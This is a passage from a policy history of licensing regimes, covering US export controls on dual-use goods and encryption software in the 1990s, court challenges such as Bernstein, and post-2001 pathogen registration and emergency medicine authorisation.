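In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), so that a buyer refused by one of them could not buy from another. It was based on an informal agreement rather than a treaty, and its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The members agreed on lists of goods, and each needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a Communist country. After China entered the Korean War, a second committee applied stricter limits to China until CoCom absorbed that committee in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can export controls win a new cold war*.

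The allies did not always cooperate. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to deliver anyway, and the administration gave up within five months. In the same period Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after telling the Japanese government that they were a simpler model. A Norwegian state company supplied the electronic controls. How much the sale helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the machines arrived.

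CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members agree on common lists, but each decides for itself what to license, and the others cannot block a sale. Members tell each other about certain sales and refusals. Changing the lists requires every member's agreement, and since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the United States and several allies have added some controls outside the arrangement.

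### An export licence, step by step

The State Department licenses exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. One example is a milling machine that moves along five axes at once and returns to the same position to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. It can cut moulds for car parts, or components for missiles and uranium centrifuges.

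The company first looks for the machine on the Commerce Control List. If it is unsure of the right entry, it can ask the bureau, which has 14 days to answer. The entry for precise machine tools lists the reasons for control, including national security and nuclear proliferation. A chart then shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. The company needs a licence to export this machine to China but not to Germany.

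Next the company checks the buyer and the use. It can sell the machine to a German car-parts maker without a licence, but it needs one if the buyer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that generally need a licence for American goods, or if it knows the buyer will pass the machine on to Iran. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

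Even where the rules require a licence, a published exception may apply, for example to some goods that go to a trade fair and come back within a year. None of the usual exceptions covers a permanent sale of this machine to China, so the company has to apply for a licence.

An exporter's application names the parties and the intended use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the bureau has nine days to decide the case, return it or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, State and Energy. Each of those has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of political appointees, then to a board chaired by the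 Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers, checking the buyer abroad or consulting other governments.

Reviewers start from a published policy. For goods under national security controls that are going to China, they favour approval if the buyer and the use are civilian, and presume denial if the item would materially help weapons production. A carmaker in Shanghai therefore has a reasonable chance of getting the machine, and a missile institute has almost none. For companies on the Entity List, reviewers usually start from denial, whatever the product.

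If the bureau intends to refuse an application, it must give the legal basis, and its specific reasons as far as security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal within the department after a final refusal. A licence usually lasts four years and covers only the stated parties and use. Officials may add conditions, such as a ban on moving the machine, and may visit the factory before or after delivery. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day it was issued.

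The bureau handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, taking an average of 38 days and approving 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. By 2025 the average had risen to 62 days and the number processed had fallen to 30,500. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited these figures in a July 2026 letter, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff.

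Exporters report much longer waits than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents put their average wait above 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with stuck applications had more reason to reply. But the official average probably understates the problem, because it covers only completed cases and leaves out applications that are still waiting. In Britain, the newer licensing system completed 92% of standard applications within 60 working days in early 2026, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*, though the comparison is rough because Britain's mix of goods differs.

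### Controlling what people know

In the 1970s, as trade with the Soviet bloc grew, the Defense Department asked a group of industry executives and officials, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, what the controls should protect. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which resulted from this work, became known as the Bucy report. It mainly argued that officials spent too much time on finished products and too little on the knowledge of how to design and make them.

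Four panels, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. They put complete factories that the seller builds and hands over at the top, along with joint ventures and licences that include extensive teaching. They put product sales without detailed operating data near the bottom, just above sales literature and trade exhibitions. The panels thought that taking a product apart seldom reveals how its maker currently produces it. A buyer who learns the manufacturing process can improve it, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

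The task force made an exception for "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. Computer-controlled machine tools often fill this role. The task force also distinguished small improvements from breakthroughs. Rivals soon make small improvements themselves, so refusing an export delays them only briefly, and the task force wanted officials to weigh that delay against the lost trade. A breakthrough can preserve a long lead, so the task force would have refused to export its key elements to anyone outside CoCom.

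The report relies on the judgement of people who knew these industries rather than on a study of actual transfers, and the task force called its own ranking "obviously arbitrary". Many members also worked for companies that stood to gain from freer product sales. Still, the panels for four quite different industries agreed closely. Congress adopted part of the argument in 1979, when it ordered the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. The list ran to hundreds of pages, and most of the product controls remained in place.

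Customs checks can stop a machine from leaving the country, but not technical knowledge shared in an American laboratory. Bucy's group noted that export law already covered teaching American technology inside the United States to citizens of Communist countries, although the people involved might not know it. Today's deemed export rule treats any release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's own country.

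A Chinese engineer at the Ohio factory can normally operate the milling machine without a licence. Before the company shows her how to build one, it needs the licence that it would need to send the drawings to China. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, and so are published information and most university research intended for publication. (How far the government could restrict published encryption software became the subject of a long dispute in the 1990s.)

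Nationality is a crude predictor of where knowledge will go. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Iran who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general proposed using country of birth instead. Universities and companies objected, and the department dropped the idea in 2006. The change would have covered a few more people with ties to a hostile government, but also many who had left to escape one.

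### Outside the ordinary rules

Set against the eight comparison questions, the export licence leaves the applicant with much weaker rights than a drug or reactor licence.

| | US export licence for a dual-use item |
|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A combination of item, destination, recipient and use |
| Who decides? | Commerce, with disputes going as high as the President |
| If the authority is silent? | No export |
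| Who proves what? | The exporter describes the buyer and use, and reviewers start from a presumption |
| How long does it last? | Usually four years |
| Public criteria and reasons? | Public lists and policies, but reasons only as far as security and foreign policy allow |
| Appeal? | Within the department, with almost no access to a court |
| Withdrawal? | At any time, without notice |

One sentence in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts export control, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, licensing and court review. Companies accused of violations still get a formal hearing before they are fined, but companies refused a licence get no formal hearing.

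Congress first wrote such an exemption in 1949. It did so because the law was temporary and closely tied to foreign policy and national security, according to *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. By 1991 the first reason plainly no longer applied. ACUS thought the second didn't justify so broad an exemption, because the ordinary law already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, and judges would still leave the government wide discretion. It recommended repeal. Congress had passed a bill allowing limited court review in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed it.

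There is a serious case for the exemption. A licence refusal may depend on intelligence that officials cannot disclose, or may be part of a negotiation with another government, and judges are poorly placed to assess either. Lawsuits would also take up staff time in a bureau that already falls behind on its work.

Cordell (1991), in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, replied with a case from 1984, when the statute and its exemption from judicial review had lapsed. The department had refused to let a company export radiation-shielding windows to nuclear plants in India, and a federal court held that it could review the refusal while deferring to the government on policy. That preliminary ruling is thin evidence on its own, but a British case adds to it. In 2019 the Court of Appeal, which had a closed procedure for secret evidence, ruled that ministers had licensed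 arms for Saudi Arabia without properly assessing past breaches of the laws of war. The government made the assessment and resumed licensing the following year.

American courts can still intervene when the department plainly exceeds its powers, but few companies can show that it has. In 2020 the department put Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denied. Esquel complained that it had received no notice and no chance to submit evidence, according to *Contrary to National Security*. It argued in court that the 2018 statute allows listing for threats such as weapons and terrorism, not for human rights abuses. Writing for the appeals court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) held that nothing clearly prohibited the department from listing the company, and repeated an earlier description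 of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a last attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

The Esquel case also shows how far export control has moved from concern with product safety. The department objected to what the buyer was doing, not to the spinning machines or their spare parts, and used access to American goods as leverage.

Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security. That may not help exporters much while the statute excludes ordinary judicial review, and Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects judges to keep upholding most Entity List decisions. The exemption from review is hardest to defend when the bureau simply delays. A court could order it to decide an application within the bureau's own 90-day limit without disclosing secrets or dictating the decision.

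### What happened to satellites

The costs of export control are hard to measure, partly because the control lists do not use the same categories as trade statistics. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the short-run cost at $9.3 billion a year and 188,000 jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the committee also cited Defense Department studies of the controls' benefits. These estimated that the United States would have had to spend a further $7.3 to $14.6 billion to keep up if the Soviet military had obtained the forbidden technology. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions, and the second came from a department that favoured the controls.

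Commercial satellites should be a cleaner test, because Congress tightened the rules for one small industry on a known date. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate and shared findings with China without a licence. A House committee concluded that such help could improve Chinese missiles, which use technology similar to that in launch rockets. Congress then moved commercial communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

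From then on, American companies needed arms export approval to sell a satellite, even to a close ally, and often to discuss its design with a foreign customer or insurer. A single controlled American part could also bring a foreign-built satellite under US rules. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering satellites "free" of such parts, which customers could launch on cheaper Chinese rockets.

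Two figures on the damage circulated widely in Washington: a fall in the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% afterwards, and a fall in the American share of satellite exports from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The export comparison starts four years before the rules changed, so some of that fall may have come earlier. Customers worldwide ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so two contracts would move the share by ten percentage points. Telecommunications companies also cut their orders after the crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were merging and improving in the same years.

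The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that the change had cost them $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. In a government survey published in 2007, space companies attributed about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales to the controls from 2003 to 2006, or $0.6 billion a year. That is about a third of the association's annual figure, even though the survey covered more than satellites. The controls probably account for only part of the market share that American companies lost.

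The security benefit is harder to judge, because nobody can observe the missiles China would have built with more American help. China did develop its own communications satellites, and launched one for Nigeria in 2007 and one for Venezuela in 2008. The Defense and State Departments concluded in 2012 that removing most commercial communications satellites from the munitions list would not harm national security. Congress allowed the change in 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China, and the Commerce Department took over licensing in November 2014.

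## 1991 to 2000: the attempt to control encryption software

In the 1990s the US government applied its export licensing system to encryption software, which anyone with a computer and a telephone line could copy and send abroad at almost no cost.

### Why key length mattered

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. An eavesdropper can try every key in turn. At a billion keys a second, this would take 18 minutes for a 40-bit key, a little over two years for a 56-bit key and about 10 billion trillion years for a 128-bit key.

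In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the 40-bit key to a message from Netscape's web browser by running about 120 workstations for eight days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

The State Department listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and body armour, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts them, said in evidence that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets keep vital information from the United States. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted this evidence in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

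US munitions rules covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Export licences for stronger products were hard to get, although banks often obtained them. In 1991 CoCom, the Western export control committee, decided to lift controls on mass-market encryption software, but the United States kept its own rules, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005). Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, whereas until 1999 French law required official permission to use strong encryption.

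### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave two friends a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to post online. It let people exchange secret email without first meeting to agree on a key. In his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann wrote that he had hurried because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to the plain text of messages.

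Zimmermann had one friend mark a posting of PGP "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he admitted that he had expected the label to control where the network sent the program, when it was only advice to readers. Volunteers around the world improved PGP, and by September 1992 it ran on several kinds of computer in about ten languages.

The Customs Service then began a criminal investigation. According to *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993), a mailing-list message, investigators demanded records of foreign distribution from ViaCrypt, a company about to sell a commercial version. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reported that the prosecutor dropped the case in January 1996 without giving reasons and warned people not to infer any change of policy. As a result, no court decided whether posting a program on an American forum counts as exporting it.

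Code was easier to export in print than on disk. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with many pages of encryption code. The department allowed the book's export but classified a disk containing the same code as a munition. Zimmermann then had PGP's code printed as a book so that readers could scan it back into a computer.

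Activists did this with version 5 in 1997. They bought 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code, took them to Norway and scanned them so that Europeans could have the program legally. A copy of the American download had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably in breach of the rules, according to the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

### Spare keys for the government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption for telephones, using 80-bit keys, but allowed the government to unlock it. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Very few people bought telephones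 containing the chip.

The administration then made spare keys one way to get export permission. President Clinton's executive order of 15 November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. In a memorandum (White House, 1996), he cited encryption's growing civilian use and the importance of the market to the American economy.

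Under the new policy, companies could export encryption products of any strength after a single review if the products included "key recovery", a built-in way for an authorised person to retrieve the key. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it.

Encryption still faced stricter rules than other software, and the usual exemption for published software did not apply to it. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), posting encryption code online without adequate precautions against foreign downloads counted as exporting it. Clinton's order allowed the department to refuse a licence even if comparable products existed abroad. The order also stated that the government could not argue about foreign availability in public or in court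 without revealing secrets.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would create a worldwide surveillance system without privacy safeguards. The policy also hurt sales. A federal advisory committee on encryption found in 1998 that foreign governments and local security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door.

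### The retreat of January 2000

By late 1999 a 56-bit key no longer offered much protection, and a federal appeals court had ruled against the controls. Congress was also considering bills on the controls, but none got past committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The administration gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses, and "retail" products to governments. Exports to the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained banned. Exporters had to submit products for a technical review, but could start selling to private customers after 30 days if the bureau did not object, the same default as in the 1938 drug law. Exporters of publicly available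 source code did not need a licence, but had to tell the government where to find the code.

Companies still had to report many exports. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government also kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Later in 2000 the bureau dropped the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

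### When a program counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. It is hard to apply to software because programmers write "source code", which people can read, and then convert it into "object code", which a computer can run. Clinton's 1996 order said that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information in it.

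Judge Charles Richey had already accepted a similar argument when Karn sued over the disk. Richey held in March 1996 that, even if the code was speech, the government was restricting it for what it did, not for the ideas it expressed. The restriction was therefore valid if it served an important interest and limited speech no more than necessary. Karn argued that people abroad could already get the code, but Richey considered that a foreign policy question for the President. He also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to classify the disk as a munition.

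Daniel Bernstein had more success in challenging the rules. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption program that filled fewer than four printed pages. The rules did not cover hash functions, a common mathematical tool, and Snuffle showed how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of English instructions and his academic paper. In 1995, after he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper.

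In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protected the code even though it also had a practical function. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that most people who export encryption code want to keep messages secret, not to discuss ideas, and that Bernstein might have a claim for his own academic work but could not challenge the whole licensing system.

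Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In his case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code. A court would consider the code's function afterwards, when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them, and the judges found the evidence so far inconclusive.

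### What a licence for speech must contain

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume that it is unconstitutional. Some licences affect speakers without being prior restraints. A newspaper may need a building permit for a new printing plant, for example, but building officials rarely get a chance to censor anything. Export officials, by contrast, decided directly whether Bernstein could publish, and could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the Ninth Circuit considered "little better than no constraint at all".

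In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for a licensing system that restrains speech:

- The authority must decide within a short, fixed time.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- The authority must itself go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The system also needs clear criteria, because a judge reviewing a refusal can do little if the official may refuse for almost any reason.

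The 90-day limit on export licensing stopped applying once officials referred an application to the President, internal appeals had no firm deadline, and the rules excluded court review. The Ninth Circuit therefore found that the system lacked the first two safeguards. It did not decide whether object code counts as speech, or whether the third safeguard applied, a point on which Supreme Court justices had disagreed. The government might have justified a prior restraint by proving that publication would directly and immediately harm national security, but it did not try to prove this.

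None of the three cases produced a lasting judgment on the licensing system. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over licensing, without deciding the constitutional questions. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

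Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government promised not to enforce parts of them (McCullagh 2003). The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent Junger's case back for reconsideration under the new rules. That holding still stands in the circuit's four states, but the court did not say how far the protection goes when the government invokes national security.

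### What foreigners could buy

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used algorithms that allow keys longer than 56 bits, and 54 of these used IDEA, a Swiss algorithm that has a 128-bit key and was also used in PGP. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average.

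The survey shows that foreigners could buy strong encryption, but not how many did. Only about a fifth of the products definitely used the stronger algorithms. Some of the increase may also be due to a better search, since the team concentrated on finding products that earlier surveys had missed. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

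A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. But some companies gained from the controls. The German firm Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within about four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market.

### The cost of export-grade encryption

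American companies complied with the limits by building weaker "export-grade" options into their products, and many of these options remained long after the limits ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited them. Browsers and websites agree on a secret key using a different type of encryption, which needs much longer keys for the same strength. The export rules had limited those longer keys to 512 bits.

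When a browser requested a secure connection, an attacker between the browser and the website could alter the request to ask for export-grade encryption. Many websites still offered it, and a bug made some browsers accept a weak key they had not asked for. The attacker could break the key with about $100 of rented computing time and then read the traffic. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable. Researchers disclosed two related attacks, Logjam and DROWN, within a year.

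The controls were only part of the cause, since companies could have removed the weak options at any time after January 2000. No crime is publicly known to have relied on FREAK. But in the 1990s officials weighed lost sales against intelligence gains, and hardly anyone considered the risk that the weak versions would still be in use fifteen years later.

### What the government gained from delay

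Defenders of the controls can argue that they kept strong encryption from many people, even though a careful spy could download PGP from 1991 onwards. Most people, including many criminals and foreign officials, use whatever security comes with their software, and American companies made much of that software. The 1996 government study found that the controls may have discouraged those companies from improving its security. Netscape produced a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else, and many Americans also used the weak version because the strong one was harder to get.

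The controls were partly meant to delay the spread of encryption. In 1996 the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, but it recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them. Ian Grigg, a cryptographer whom Muffett quotes in *The PGPi scanning project*, called the later relaxation a "tactical withdrawal" from controls the government could no longer maintain.

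It is hard to say how long the delay lasted. Gmail did not encrypt all its users' connections by default until 2010, and encrypted pages became the majority on the web only around 2017. The export limits had ended long before, so much of the delay must have had other causes, such as the price of security certificates and the extra load on servers. The controls can plausibly account for several years of delay in the 1990s, when companies were designing the first mass-market internet software. That delay may have been very valuable to the NSA, but the records that could show this are secret. It also left ordinary users with weaker protection against both criminals and governments.

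### Why encryption was hard to contain

Encryption programs were small, and their methods were public. Early versions of PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and Snuffle was short enough to retype in an afternoon. Zimmermann took PGP's algorithms from published academic papers, so another programmer could have rebuilt the program even if every copy had disappeared.

Encryption software could run on an ordinary home computer, so officials had no scarce machine to license instead. The United States also had no monopoly on the expertise. In October 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as its new encryption standard.

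The controls had the most effect on large companies, which had export businesses to lose and whose products the government could easily inspect. They had much less effect on volunteers who gave software away.

Software is easier to contain if few people hold it, nobody has published the method, it needs scarce or expensive equipment to run, and foreign makers have no equivalent. A company can also keep a program on its own computers and let customers use it over a network without giving them a copy. Secrecy is the most fragile of these conditions, because a single leak can end it permanently. If the software needs expensive equipment, fewer people can use a leaked copy, at least until computing becomes cheaper.

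## 2001 to 2025: pathogen registration and emergency authorisation of medicines

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American news organisations and the offices of two senators. The spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. Over the next three years, Congress restricted access to dangerous microbes and made it easier to use unapproved medicines in an emergency.

### Who may keep a pathogen

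Before 1997, almost no federal law prevented Americans from buying microbes that infect people. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a national culture collection. Its staff grew suspicious when he called to complain about the delay, and police later found the vials unopened in his car. He had broken no law on pathogens but pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

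In 1996 Congress required laboratories to register before they sent or received listed pathogens, but not if they only kept them. After the anthrax letters, the FBI asked for the names of all laboratories that held the bacterium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could name only those that had sent or received it since April 1997.

Congress closed this gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing the listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Restricted persons include people charged with or convicted of a serious crime, unlawful drug users, and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended registration to any laboratory that possesses a select agent, and required approval for each person with access.

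A laboratory now applies to register for particular agents and names the people who need to handle them. Those people submit fingerprints, the FBI searches its records, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides whether to approve access. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and it must get permission for each transfer and immediately report any theft, loss or release. Since 2012, stricter rules have applied to the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories must keep these agents behind three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and must continually assess whether staff are suitable.

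The Federal Select Agent Program reported that 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had access at the end of 2024. During the year officials granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully. Refusals may be rare because people who would fail the check do not apply. Inspectors made 196 visits, and officials did not suspend or revoke any organisation's registration.

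A records check cannot identify a dangerous person with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacterium, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, neither registration nor a records check would have stopped him. The continuing assessments required since 2012 are meant to address this kind of threat.

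Anyone with some microbiological training can isolate anthrax bacteria and several other select agents from soil or animals, so the controls do more to restrict access to the smallpox virus, which survives only in laboratories. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers. That is a good record, but nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without the controls.

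Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and relied on public health rules that have required scientists to have a licence for dangerous pathogens since 1900. France adopted controls backed by criminal penalties. *Bacillus anthracis, "la maladie du charbon", Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* describes these controls as drastically restrictive.

### What registration did to research

Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

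| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's summary of the study, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, gives a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, and registration cannot be the reason. Dividing by that rise leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

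Even these figures probably overstate the laws' effect. Morse points out that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-security laboratories. Funding also grew enormously after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives far more money usually produces fewer papers per additional dollar.

The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security check as the most effective part of the system. Many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The laws made the work slower and more expensive but did not drive researchers away, at least while government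 funding was generous.

The list of agents can also shrink, because officials must review it every two years. In January 2025 the Department of Agriculture removed an animal virus, a plant disease and three species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that infects livestock and people (APHIS, 2024).

### An export licence for a scientific paper

Registration controls access to a microbe but not to instructions for making a more dangerous one. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had got a similar result.

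In December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could not stop publication, and in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of both papers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May. He did not need an export licence, because American rules exempt most university research intended for publication.

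The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing his H5N1 paper. EU export controls exempt "basic scientific research", but ministers considered his work applied, and they had no other legal means of reviewing the paper. Fouchier at first planned to publish without permission, for which he could have faced six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest and received the licence in late April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

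His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. A district court upheld it in September 2013, but an appeals court annulled that judgment in July 2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no grounds for complaint. No higher court has decided whether the research was basic or applied. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen concluded that a scientist who objects must sue before applying for a licence, which could delay a paper for years.

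There is a reasonable case for reviewing such a paper before publication, since nobody can recall it afterwards. But the licence came too late, after the team had finished the work, Fouchier had described it at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscript. Van der Bruggen and others proposed assessing the danger when scientists apply for funding, and again if the results are surprising. The United States later used its control of research money in this way. From October 2014 to December 2017, it paused new funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, but privately funded work could continue.

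### How an emergency use authorisation works

The anthrax letters also showed that doctors had no quick way to give patients unapproved drugs. They could do so only through clinical trials and a few similar schemes, which required too much paperwork for a city that had just been attacked. Congress created an emergency route for the armed forces in 2003 and extended it to civilians in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004. The first emergency use authorisation, in January 2005, covered an anthrax vaccine for troops. A federal judge had stopped compulsory vaccination three months earlier because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax.

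The power is in section 564 of the federal drug law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. It involves three decisions:

1. A cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or "a significant potential" for one. The Homeland Security Secretary does this for a domestic attack, the Defense Secretary for a military emergency, and the Health Secretary for a public health emergency. An official finding that a particular agent poses a material threat to the country can also serve.
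2. The Health Secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations for a type of product, such as tests or drugs.
3. The FDA authorises a particular product for a stated use.

For the third decision, the FDA must conclude that the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease and that no adequate, approved alternative is available. It must also find it reasonable to believe, based on all the available evidence, including any controlled trials, that the product "may be effective", whereas ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug works. The product's "known and potential benefits" must outweigh its known and potential risks, so officials may count benefits not yet demonstrated.

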